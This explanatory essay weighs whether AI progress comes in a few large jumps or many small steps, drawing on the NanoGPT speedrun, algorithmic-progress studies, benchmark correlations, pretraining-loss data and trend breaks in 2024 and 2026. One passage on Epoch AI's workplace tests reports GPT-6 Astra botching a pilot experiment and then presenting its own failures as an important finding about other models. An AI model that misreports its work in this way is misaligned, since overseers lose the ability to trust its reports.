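Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut training from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. METR (2026) classified the records with help from an AI coding tool. Shallow ideas, such as updating a software library, and moderate ones, such as adapting a known technique, together produced a speedup of about 21x, or about 89% of the total gain on a log scale. Deeper ideas contributed the remaining 1.5x. These included Muon, a new method of adjusting a model's parameters that developers later used in much larger models.

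A shallow idea can still give a large gain. One contributor switched to FlexAttention, a newly released tool, and sped up training by 30%, nearly a tenth of the total speedup on a log scale. METR's categories describe how original an idea was, so the 89% can't be compared directly with the 88% from Gundlach and colleagues.

METR (2026) also looked at the size of the steps in a follow-up study that July. Training time fell by 57% from record 19 in January 2025 to record 82 in April 2026, and no single record cut it by more than 8%. The largest step was therefore only about a tenth of the total gain on a log scale. METR estimates that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, with no clear rise as training time halved from about three minutes to one and a half. The effort estimates are rough because they rely on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's guesses from the code.

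Progress was less even over calendar time. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025) reports that the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, after contestants had applied a long list of improvements. The record then fell by about 20% in three months. Someone looking only at the first half of that year might have concluded that little improvement was left.

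### How both records can be right

The speedrun began after the two largest changes had already happened. It started from a transformer, and its rules keep the model close to one size, so it understates the value of improvements that help much more at larger scale. In effect, it measures the part of progress to which Gundlach and colleagues assign only 12% of the log gain. That part can consist of many small steps while two large ones account for most of the total gain.

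Suppose a field first gains 1,300x from two changes, which is roughly the combined total in the study, and then 31x from many small ones. The two large changes account for about two-thirds of the log gain. We can't join the studies this way, because they cover different scales and some of the same improvements, and the speedrun measures time instead of operations. But the example shows that progress can be smooth in one period even when most of the overall gain comes from a few large steps.

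The contest also benefits from work done elsewhere. METR divided the speedup by where the ideas came from:

| Origin of the idea | Speedup | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from outside the contest | 6.7x | 55% |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0x | 32% |
| Invented in the contest | 1.6x | 14% |

Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. Because other people had already developed most of the ideas used early on, each 1% improvement cost contestants only about $200 of labor at that stage, compared with $2,500 later. METR also estimates that invented improvements took about eight times more effort per 1% than copied ones. Contestants can therefore make many easy improvements by copying a few difficult discoveries made elsewhere.

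The two sources also define a step differently. The speedrun records any change that beats the previous time, so it produces a long list of small advances. Gundlach and colleagues treat the entire move from LSTMs to transformers as one advance, although researchers had worked on its parts separately. Splitting it into several steps would make their history look smoother.

The apparent pace also depends heavily on the starting point. A 31-fold speedup in 22 months is about 6.5x a year, but METR cites two analyses that start from the original GPT-2 in 2019, and both find that the operations needed fell by a factor of only 1.6 to 1.7 a year. The contest's first records came mostly from adopting techniques that other researchers already used.

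### The rest of the progress

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that people use the term "algorithmic progress" for several different things. He thinks changes to the core learning method, apart from the transformer itself, have made training perhaps ten times more efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year. He treats methods for handling longer texts separately because he can't say how much they help. Engineering for particular chips and models might give a 20x improvement over a careless early version, but this gain is limited because chips can't run at more than 100% of their capacity. Many of the speedrun's gains came from this kind of engineering, including a 9% improvement from updating a software package.

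The fourth category is better data. The last covers changes that efficiency doesn't capture well, including reasoning and the ability to work with images. Gundlach and colleagues tested neither category.

As a check, Byrnes compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with a model called nanochat that matches it on a set of knowledge and reasoning tasks for $73. He suggests this breakdown of the roughly 600-fold saving:

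| Source | Gain | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 8x | 33% |
| Cheaper hardware | 6x | 28% |
| Better learning methods | 5x | 25% |
| Engineering for particular chips and models | 2.5x | 14% |

These figures are guesses that fit the total, and Byrnes stresses that he isn't an expert on training language models. After comments from readers, he raised his estimate for learning methods from 3–5x to 10x. Still, the comparison shows that measuring loss on fixed text can leave out much of the progress. Ho also thinks that better data explains a large part of recent progress. Capabilities kept improving in a year when training compute grew little, which scale-dependent methods alone can't easily explain. If this data work consists of thousands of separate efforts to collect, write and filter text, AI progress is smoother than the study of algorithms suggests.

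AI companies may know more. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that every leading AI company regularly finds improvements, often worth about 1.2x, sometimes about 2x, and once in a while about 10x. It takes about 13 improvements of 1.2x to equal one of 10x, so whether large improvements account for most of the progress depends on how often each size occurs, and he gave no figures for that.

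Amodei also guessed that methods were improving by about 4x a year. Byrnes suspects that this counts some gains twice. For example, a company might buy more chips, drop from using 60% of their capacity to 40% because of delays between them, and then return to 60% through better engineering. The engineering makes training 1.5 times faster, but only restores the earlier rate of use. If the company counts this speedup as an improvement in methods and the new chips as growth in compute, it counts part of the same gain twice.

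### One idea, many years of gains

A single large advance can look like steady progress if its benefits arrive gradually. Byrnes imagines that researchers switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then discover nothing else. If the transformer's advantage becomes ten times larger by 2025 as companies train bigger models, the method used in *Algorithmic progress in language models* would show steady improvement of about 39% a year, but all of it would come from one idea and growing compute.

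Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the reference point. They take a series of ever-larger transformers that all use the same efficient design. The advantage of these models over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, which suggests rapid progress, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at 2x, which suggests none.

This also complicates Hanson's answer about ImageNet. He wanted to compare progress with the resources behind it, but there is no single correct way to divide credit between methods and compute when each makes the other more valuable. If researchers switch to the transformer while models are small, the switch accounts for a 7.9x gain and later growth in compute accounts for the rest. If they increase compute before switching, the switch accounts for 29x or more.

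Hanson can reasonably say that capabilities still improved gradually, which is what matters for his claim that no team suddenly jumps ahead. But that gradual improvement then depends on compute continuing to grow. If compute grows more slowly, gains from existing scale-dependent methods will slow too, even if researchers work as hard as before. This also limits how far AI could speed up its own development without more compute. A forecaster who extends the past rate of algorithmic progress assumes that compute will keep growing or that new ideas will sustain progress if it doesn't.

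Scale-dependent methods also concentrate gains among companies with large budgets, which benefit far more from the same published discovery than small companies do. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic gains might total only about 20x at 10¹⁶ operations, compared with thousands at the largest scales. But this doesn't put one company ahead of rivals with similar budgets.

Such methods can also be hard to recognize early. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models, where memory wasn't a major problem, so its benefits weren't obvious. It later became important in large models. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods might even perform worse than existing ones in small tests and better in large ones. A major advance could then be available for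 years before any training run was large enough to reveal it.

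## Is intelligence made of many narrow tools or a few general ones?

Hanson's forecast assumes that AI researchers will keep finding advances of about the same size as before. Whether they will depends partly on what is left to find. If human-level intelligence has 100,000 separate parts, no single one can matter much, and past discoveries are a fair sample of future ones. If it has ten, most of them must be large, and researchers may not have reached them yet. In a conversation with AI Impacts, Hanson called such an undiscovered part the "mother lode" and doubted that it exists. We can't settle the question from the record of progress alone, because we would see small steps in either case until somebody found a large part.

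### Hanson's case for many tools

Hanson starts from tools in general, including the skills people learn at school and the methods companies use. A few of these are useful almost everywhere, but he thinks the many specific ones provide most of the total value, so improving any one of them changes little. If a method provides 1% of what a company can do, making it twice as good adds only another 1%.

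He expects minds to work the same way. He thinks human brains are smart mainly because they contain many powerful modules, none of them fully general, and use many of them for each task. In 2019 he thought engineers couldn't reproduce even an insect's full range of behavior, however much computing power they had, because an insect's intelligence lies in reliably handling many small problems in complicated surroundings.

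Hanson also has an explanation for why other people expect something simpler. He thinks academics admire fields like quantum mechanics, where a few ideas explain a great deal, and picture intelligence as whatever made the mathematician John von Neumann so good at such work. It is easier to imagine that von Neumann had five things that worked better than other people's than that he had 100,000. Hanson prefers evidence from competing companies and organisms, which succeed through many small advantages. His explanation may account for the popularity of the belief in a simple core, but it doesn't show that the belief is false.

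The comparison with schools and companies is also incomplete, because adding up the value of specific skills leaves out the value of being able to learn them. A student may learn a thousand specific skills, but uses the same brain to learn them all.

### The case for a simple core

Yudkowsky thinks the ability to learn and reason is the important part of intelligence. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that a relatively simple core structure explains why complicated thinking machines work at all. His main evidence is the range of problems humans can solve. Natural selection favored ancestors who could make stone tools and outwit their rivals. It could not have favored skill at rocketry, yet people went to the moon, which is hard to explain if every kind of problem needs its own evolved tool.

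Hanson can answer that achievements like moon rockets came mostly from culture, since the engineers who built them relied on centuries of accumulated knowledge. But if so, the ability to absorb culture itself looks like a very general tool.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI systems by reward, found a similar pattern in the history of AI. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped for a while. As computing became cheaper, more general programs overtook them by searching through more possibilities or learning from more data. In speech recognition, for example, statistical methods beat programs that contained expert knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. He described similar histories in chess, Go and computer vision.

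Sutton's essay partly supports both sides. He credits long-run progress to two general methods, search and learning, but he also thinks the contents of minds are hopelessly complex and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to describe them. A trained model could therefore contain 100,000 tools, as Hanson would expect, even though its developers only had to find the method that produces them. A forecast of lumpiness should depend on how many things researchers have to discover, which could be far fewer than the parts in the finished system.

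A general method can still bring gradual gains. Sutton's explanation depends on computing getting cheaper, which has happened fairly steadily, and much of the transformer's benefit also arrived over years.

### Steady factors and sudden results

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that people can learn so many tasks quickly because of a few factors, such as the ability to process culture. He thinks almost every task requires a nearly human level of these factors. If so, AI could improve steadily for years while surpassing people at very few tasks, then surpass them at many soon after it came close to human level on these factors.

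The invented example below has two factors, and human level is 100 on both. In year 0, AI scores 50 on learning from text and 40 on correcting its own mistakes. Both scores rise by 10 points a year.

| Task | Learning from text needed | Correcting mistakes needed | First year AI can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add columns of figures | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Translate a letter | 80 | 60 | 3 |
| Prepare a company's accounts | 80 | 90 | 5 |
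| Run a software project | 90 | 90 | 5 |
| Diagnose a rare illness | 95 | 90 | 5 |
| Write a good biography | 95 | 90 | 5 |
| Design a new experiment | 95 | 100 | 6 |

In year 4, AI can do two of the seven tasks. A year later it can do six, although neither factor has sped up. The jump happens because most of the thresholds are close together. If they were far apart, the number of tasks would rise more evenly.

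Shah therefore dislikes counting tasks, since the count probably wouldn't measure progress well until AI was near human level. Hanson's preferred measure, the share of jobs that AI can do more cheaply than people, is a similar count and could give late warning. Such a jump needn't put one team ahead, though, because rivals with similar scores on the factors would reach the thresholds at about the same time.

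The Remote Labor Index is a real count of this kind. It measures the share of paid freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, that an AI agent completes at least as well as a human professional. The best agent completed 2.5% when the index appeared in 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic reported about 21% for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

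Over the same range, Epoch AI's index rose much less. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 169 in October (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). At the average rate of 14 points a year, that five-point gain is about four months of progress, but the share of completed projects nearly doubled.

This fits Shah's model, but many narrow tools could produce the same pattern. If a project needs 20 separate skills and fails when any of them goes wrong, an AI that gets each skill right 90% of the time completes 12% of such projects (0.9²⁰). At 95% it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. So a rapid rise in completed tasks is weak evidence for a few general factors.

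It is also hard to show that the underlying factors rise smoothly. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that every available scale measures something related to capability rather than capability itself. The spacing of scores on Epoch AI's index, like that of IQ scores, depends on modeling assumptions, so equal steps on the index may not be equal steps in ability.

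### Human and chimpanzee brains

Hanson said that brain architecture is one kind of evidence that could change his mind. He thinks culture accounts for so much of human success that a person without it wouldn't be much more capable than a chimpanzee.

An experiment by Herrmann and colleagues fits this account. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), they gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged two and a half. The two groups did about equally well on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but the children did about twice as well on social problems, such as copying a solution that someone had shown them.

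Recent studies of brain tissue also mostly support Hanson. *Comparative transcriptomics reveals human-specific cortical features* (Jorstad et al., 2023) measured gene activity in more than 570,000 cell nuclei from one region of the cortex in humans, chimpanzees, gorillas and two species of monkey. Humans and the other apes had similar cell types arranged in similar layers. Only a few hundred genes had patterns of activity unique to humans.

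The arcuate fascicle is a bundle of nerve fibers that connects language areas in the human brain. Researchers had believed that its connection to one of these areas, the middle temporal gyrus, existed only in humans. *Long arcuate fascicle in wild and captive chimpanzees* (Becker et al., 2025) reports the same connection, though weaker, in detailed post-mortem scans of chimpanzee brains. This suggests that evolution strengthened an existing pathway.

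Researchers could still have missed a small but crucial difference. Hanson points out that a program with 100,000 lines of code may spend 90% of its time running 100 of them. Because a brain runs its parts in parallel, those 100 lines would correspond to 90% of its volume. Someone who understood that 90% could still know very little about the whole program. Similarly, researchers could find the same common cell types in two species and miss a rare but crucial circuit.

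People who believe in a simple core can also accept all of these findings. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, and *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) reports that they have about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of their size. Perhaps primates already had a general design, and a larger version was enough to support culture. This is evidence against a late breakthrough in brain architecture, but it doesn't show whether the shared architecture is one general tool or thousands of narrow ones. If AI is more like one general tool, an existing design could become far more capable with more compute and no new discovery.

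### Why benchmark scores rise together

If current AI models have a few general abilities, a model that does well on one benchmark should usually do well on others. In data from Epoch AI, the typical correlation between models' rankings on two benchmarks is 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as math or coding, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

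Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. That sum captured about half the variation, and all its large weights were positive. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed a similar pattern in human test scores in 1904 and explained it by proposing a single general intelligence.

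But scores can rise together without a general ability. Developers improve many skills at once, so newer models beat older ones on almost everything. Suppose two skills have nothing to do with each other except that both improve over time. Let R be the variance in scores that comes from release dates, divided by the variance from everything else. If R is the same for both skills, the correlation between them is

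correlation = R / (R + 1)

R might be 9 for models released over many years and 0.25 for models released within a few months of one another, which gives correlations of 0.9 and 0.2. Epoch AI warns that the range of release dates affects its own figures. For example, its data on METR's time horizons run from a 2019 version of GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and those two models would rank in the same order on nearly any test.

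The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that many independent abilities can also produce Spearman's pattern if each test uses a large sample of them, because the tests then overlap. If every test requires a random 70% of a large set of equally important abilities, any two tests will correlate at about 0.7. A general factor in the scores is thus compatible with Hanson's many tools.

*Benchmark Scores* calls the two possibilities "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the contingent case, developers have to improve each ability separately, and they do so because customers want all of them. Past systems have resembled both. AlphaGo could play only Go, but early large language models beat specialized programs at many language tasks after learning to predict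 ordinary web text.

The analysis also found a second component, much weaker than the general one and barely distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on it were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and very hard math, and the top five were all Claude models. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent case, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and this hadn't made its models exceptional at advanced math. A similar split appeared in 2026. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's math index but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

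AI could still improve quickly and broadly in the contingent case, but only while developers kept paying for specialized data and training in each area. That would resemble Hanson's picture of many separate improvements, though possibly much faster than he expected.

### Where ability fails to carry over

One way to distinguish the two cases is to test models on something unusual that they haven't seen in training. The sequel to the card-based video game Slay the Spire comes fairly close, because it appeared only in 2026. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs at the hardest level of the original, which models know a lot about, and 35% at the hardest level of the sequel, which is easier. The best human players win about 85% and 95%, respectively. Astra's skill was therefore not limited to a familiar game, although the two games are similar. In another game-based test,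 EBR-bench, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found little evidence that models learn from experience when they play repeatedly. People depend on that kind of learning in most jobs.

In October 2026, Epoch AI also tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand over the task to a model.

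The models did better at clearly defined work such as coding than at work that required judgment. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it allowed them too little text to work with, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the tested models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart.

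Epoch AI then tested six newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two were roughly tied on Epoch AI's index. Models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

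The 17-point gap between two models with similar index scores suggests that real work requires abilities the index doesn't capture, which favors Hanson's view. But many of the failures look alike. A model that can't tell when its work is poor will struggle with charts, experiments and reports for the same reason. If that explains the failures, a single lagging ability is holding back many tasks, as in Shah's model, and improving it could help with all of them. The test covers only a few tasks at one organization, which isn't enough to determine which explanation is right. A more informative test would be to train a model to check its own work on one kind of task and see whether it also improved at the others.

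## Has AI progress broken with its earlier trend?

One fast year wouldn't show that AI is fundamentally different from the rest of computing. The CPLEX solver, an ordinary piece of software, once became about ten times faster in a single release. To conclude that AI is different, we would need to see something in the data that ordinary technical fields rarely produce.

| What to examine | An ordinary fast period | A difference in kind |
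|---|---|---|
| Measures | One or two speed up | Several independent ones speed up together |
| Inputs | Progress speeds up because spending does | Progress speeds up more than inputs can explain |
| Breadth | A few favored tasks improve quickly | Most kinds of work improve quickly |
| Leading team | Months ahead | Years ahead |

The rows on measures, inputs and breadth are about pace, while the last row is about concentration. One company could build a long lead even if the field as a whole never sped up.

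### The break of 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change of pace on four measures. Two were the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon, which the researchers put on a logarithmic scale so that steady doubling gives a straight line. They built the other two themselves, one from several math benchmarks and the other from WeirdML V2, in which models get five attempts to write working code without outside tools.

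To compare models that had taken different math tests, they estimated an ability θ for each model, and a difficulty b and a sharpness a for each question:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a model whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance.

The researchers then fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and a third was a line with a single bend at whatever date fitted best. The other five speed up continuously, ranging from a line with a slight upward curve to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

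A flexible curve can follow past data closely and still forecast badly, so the researchers judged each curve by its predictions. For the capabilities index, they started with models released up to June 2024, predicted scores for the next six months and calculated the typical error. They repeated these steps, adding one more model each time, until the data ran out.

On three of the four measures, the pair of lines predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times faster than other models. The broad result held after a correction for companies releasing models more often. But on any single measure, several of the accelerating curves did about as well, so we can't tell from the data whether AI moved to a new steady pace or is still speeding up.

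WeirdML was the exception, as a single straight line fitted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers hadn't focused their training on such restricted conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a break.

The jump is some evidence of lumpy progress, but it may not have come from one invention. Within a few months, developers both expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes, and let models use more compute on each answer.

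### METR's time horizons

METR's record goes back further. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR times skilled people on each task, gives the same task to an AI agent several times, and fits a curve that we can write as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and k is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Individual tasks vary more than this suggests. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results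 on the rest.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the tasks and recalculated the trend in January 2026. In November, Kinniment and colleagues added much harder tasks and reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

| Models and tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019, original tasks | 196 days | 3.6x |
| From 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 4.6x |
| From 2023, revised tasks | 131 days | 7x |
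| From 2024, original tasks | 109 days | 10x |
| From 2024, revised tasks | 89 days | 17x |
| November 2026 report, harder tasks | About 110 days | 10x |

The time horizon has clearly grown faster since 2023 or 2024 than it did before. On a logarithmic scale, doubling every 3.6 months is about twice as fast as doubling every seven months, a speedup close to Epoch AI's result. But the November figure shows no faster growth than the earlier estimates that start in 2024, so it gives no sign of another break in 2026.

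The speed-up also came without a very large jump. Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been good arguments for expecting a horizon of eight hours by August 2025, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. GPT-5, released that month, fell nearly two doublings short of that. Greenblatt estimated that progress in 2025 was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate. This supports Hanson's view on lumpiness, though not his view on pace.

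### The break in pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published data showing a much sharper change in trend. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that developers should share their pretraining loss as a common measure of progress, and released OpenAI's figures for models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured all the models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training.

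Researchers calculate the loss by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each correct next piece of text, then averaging the results (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 10% gives 2.3. Calculating e⁻ˡᵒˢˢ converts a loss back into a typical probability (the geometric mean). The losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

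| Model or milestone | Loss | Typical probability of the correct next piece |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to these losses, leaving out an unreleased OpenAI model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. At the new rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with almost three years at the old rate.

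Nine months of progress at the new rate lowers the loss by about 0.117, which would have taken 5.3 years at the old rate. Even if all of that progress had come from one model, the model would have been about 4.6 years ahead of the old trend, less than half the lead AI Impacts requires for a moderate jump.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither Epoch AI's benchmark index nor a similar one from METR departed from its trend when loss did. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use multiple pieces of output. Loss measures how well a model predicts one piece of text at a time, while a benchmark lets it write at length before giving an answer.

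In 2024, AI capability rose while pretraining loss hardly changed. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 14 points a year, that gap is about 19 months of progress, and much of it came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure.

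Progress on benchmarks therefore sped up in 2024, when loss barely moved. In 2026 loss began to fall faster, but the benchmark indexes kept to their trend. The 2024 break appears on several measures of what models can do, while the evidence for the 2026 break is so far a single measure from one company. The 2026 break may still show up in benchmarks later, because developers give the better pretrained models further training.

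The loss record also has weaknesses. OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the bend comes from how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out. OpenAI also began splitting text into longer pieces, which are harder to predict, when it introduced GPT-4o. If it didn't correct for the change, the figures would understate progress before 2026 and make the later fall look more unusual.

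### Two companies, two breaks

Anthropic's models may also show a break in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's progress using private data. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that progress was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

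The blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. Anthropic may have gained from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If a second cause had doubled the pace of the whole field again, the best available models would now be improving at four times the original rate, but they are not improving that fast.

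A jump could also explain part of Anthropic's break. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's chart and found that a one-off jump at Anthropic's large Mythos model, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, fit the points fairly well. With so few points, a jump and a change of slope are hard to tell apart. But they lead to different forecasts, because a jump moves every later model ahead by a fixed amount, while a steeper slope keeps adding to the lead.

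### How much of the speed-up money and compute explain

Hanson's advice to compare gains with the resources behind them applies here too. The training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so faster compute growth can't explain why progress on benchmarks sped up in 2024. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that growth in the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

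But companies also changed how they used their compute. Suppose reinforcement learning goes from 1% of a company's training compute to half of it within a year, while the total grows fivefold. Reinforcement learning then gets 250 times as much compute as the year before. After that, its compute can outgrow the total by at most a factor of two. If this shift explains part of the 2024 break, progress should eventually slow, because companies can make the shift only once. METR's November figures do not yet show a slowdown.

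Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, so some of the apparent progress might come from higher spending. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that most of it doesn't depend on costs rising too fast to continue. A commenter on the post suggests checking whether the cost of running the models doubles faster than the time horizon does. A task that takes a person ten times as long costs about ten times as much in wages. If the AI's cost also rises tenfold, the AI is as expensive relative to the person as before. If it rises a hundredfold, some of the longer horizon comes from spending that can't keep growing at that rate.

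METR has proposed measuring AI agents' ability by the budget at which people start to outperform them. With a small budget, current agents usually achieve more than people do for the same money, but their results improve less as the budget grows, so people eventually overtake them. This measure already takes cost into account.

Compute prices are a more indirect check. If better methods make each chip more useful, people should be willing to pay more for it. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought prices might be rising for this reason in early 2026. But prices would also rise if more people wanted to use AI, so higher prices are weak evidence that methods have improved.

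The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the break in pretraining loss can be explained without a new source of progress. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and could apply two years of accumulated research at once, using chips it already had. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming together, and METR's chart bends at around that time.

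Loss fell by about 0.23 over the roughly four years between GPT-3.5 and the model at 0.76, or nearly 0.06 a year. This average is between two and three times the slow rate and a little over a third of the fast one. If gw is right, it is a better guide to the future than either of METR's two lines.

The total fall in loss looks compatible with ordinary growth in resources and methods, though that leaves its timing unexplained. Suppose OpenAI's loss follows the kind of curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, with their exponent of 0.093 for a modern transformer. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would then take about 130 times more compute if no model could get below 0.5 on this code, or about 1,200 times more if the limit were 0.6. Compute growing fivefold a year increases 280 times over three and a half years, and better methods add to that. This is only a rough check, because the exponent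 comes from much smaller models and different text. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute in place of dates, which would help to settle the question.

Growth in total compute doesn't explain the 2024 break, but a one-time shift towards reinforcement learning could explain a good part of it. The case for an unusual break in 2026 is weaker, because delayed progress would produce the same curve.

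### Beyond mathematics and code

Epoch AI warns that the three measures on which it found acceleration rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Developers have worked hard on both, and both suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that can't be checked this way.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, often with less reliable data. METR found similar exponential trends in these areas but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by factors of hundreds or more. Exponential progress is therefore fairly broad, but these results don't show that the 2024 break was equally broad.

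The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index are better evidence about varied work. The best agent's success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026. The odds of success rose 27-fold in those 13 months, from about one success for every 39 failures to about seven for every ten.

This pace is extraordinary, but the index is too new to show whether it breaks with the earlier trend. If the odds had always grown at that rate, the best agent would have completed about 0.1% of the projects in late 2024. Both a steady trend and a sudden take-off would therefore have produced scores near zero until the index began.

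ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments, has the same limitation as math and code, in that a computer can score it automatically. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard setup and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3%. With a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. These results count against the idea that AI has improved only on familiar problems.

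Some of METR's new tasks require more judgment. Newsroom America reports that models are still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They also still design evaluations that METR's staff can't use, but their ratings have improved. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" in November 2026, while every model was "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Judgment is therefore improving from a low level, but METR has too few of these tasks to measure how fast.

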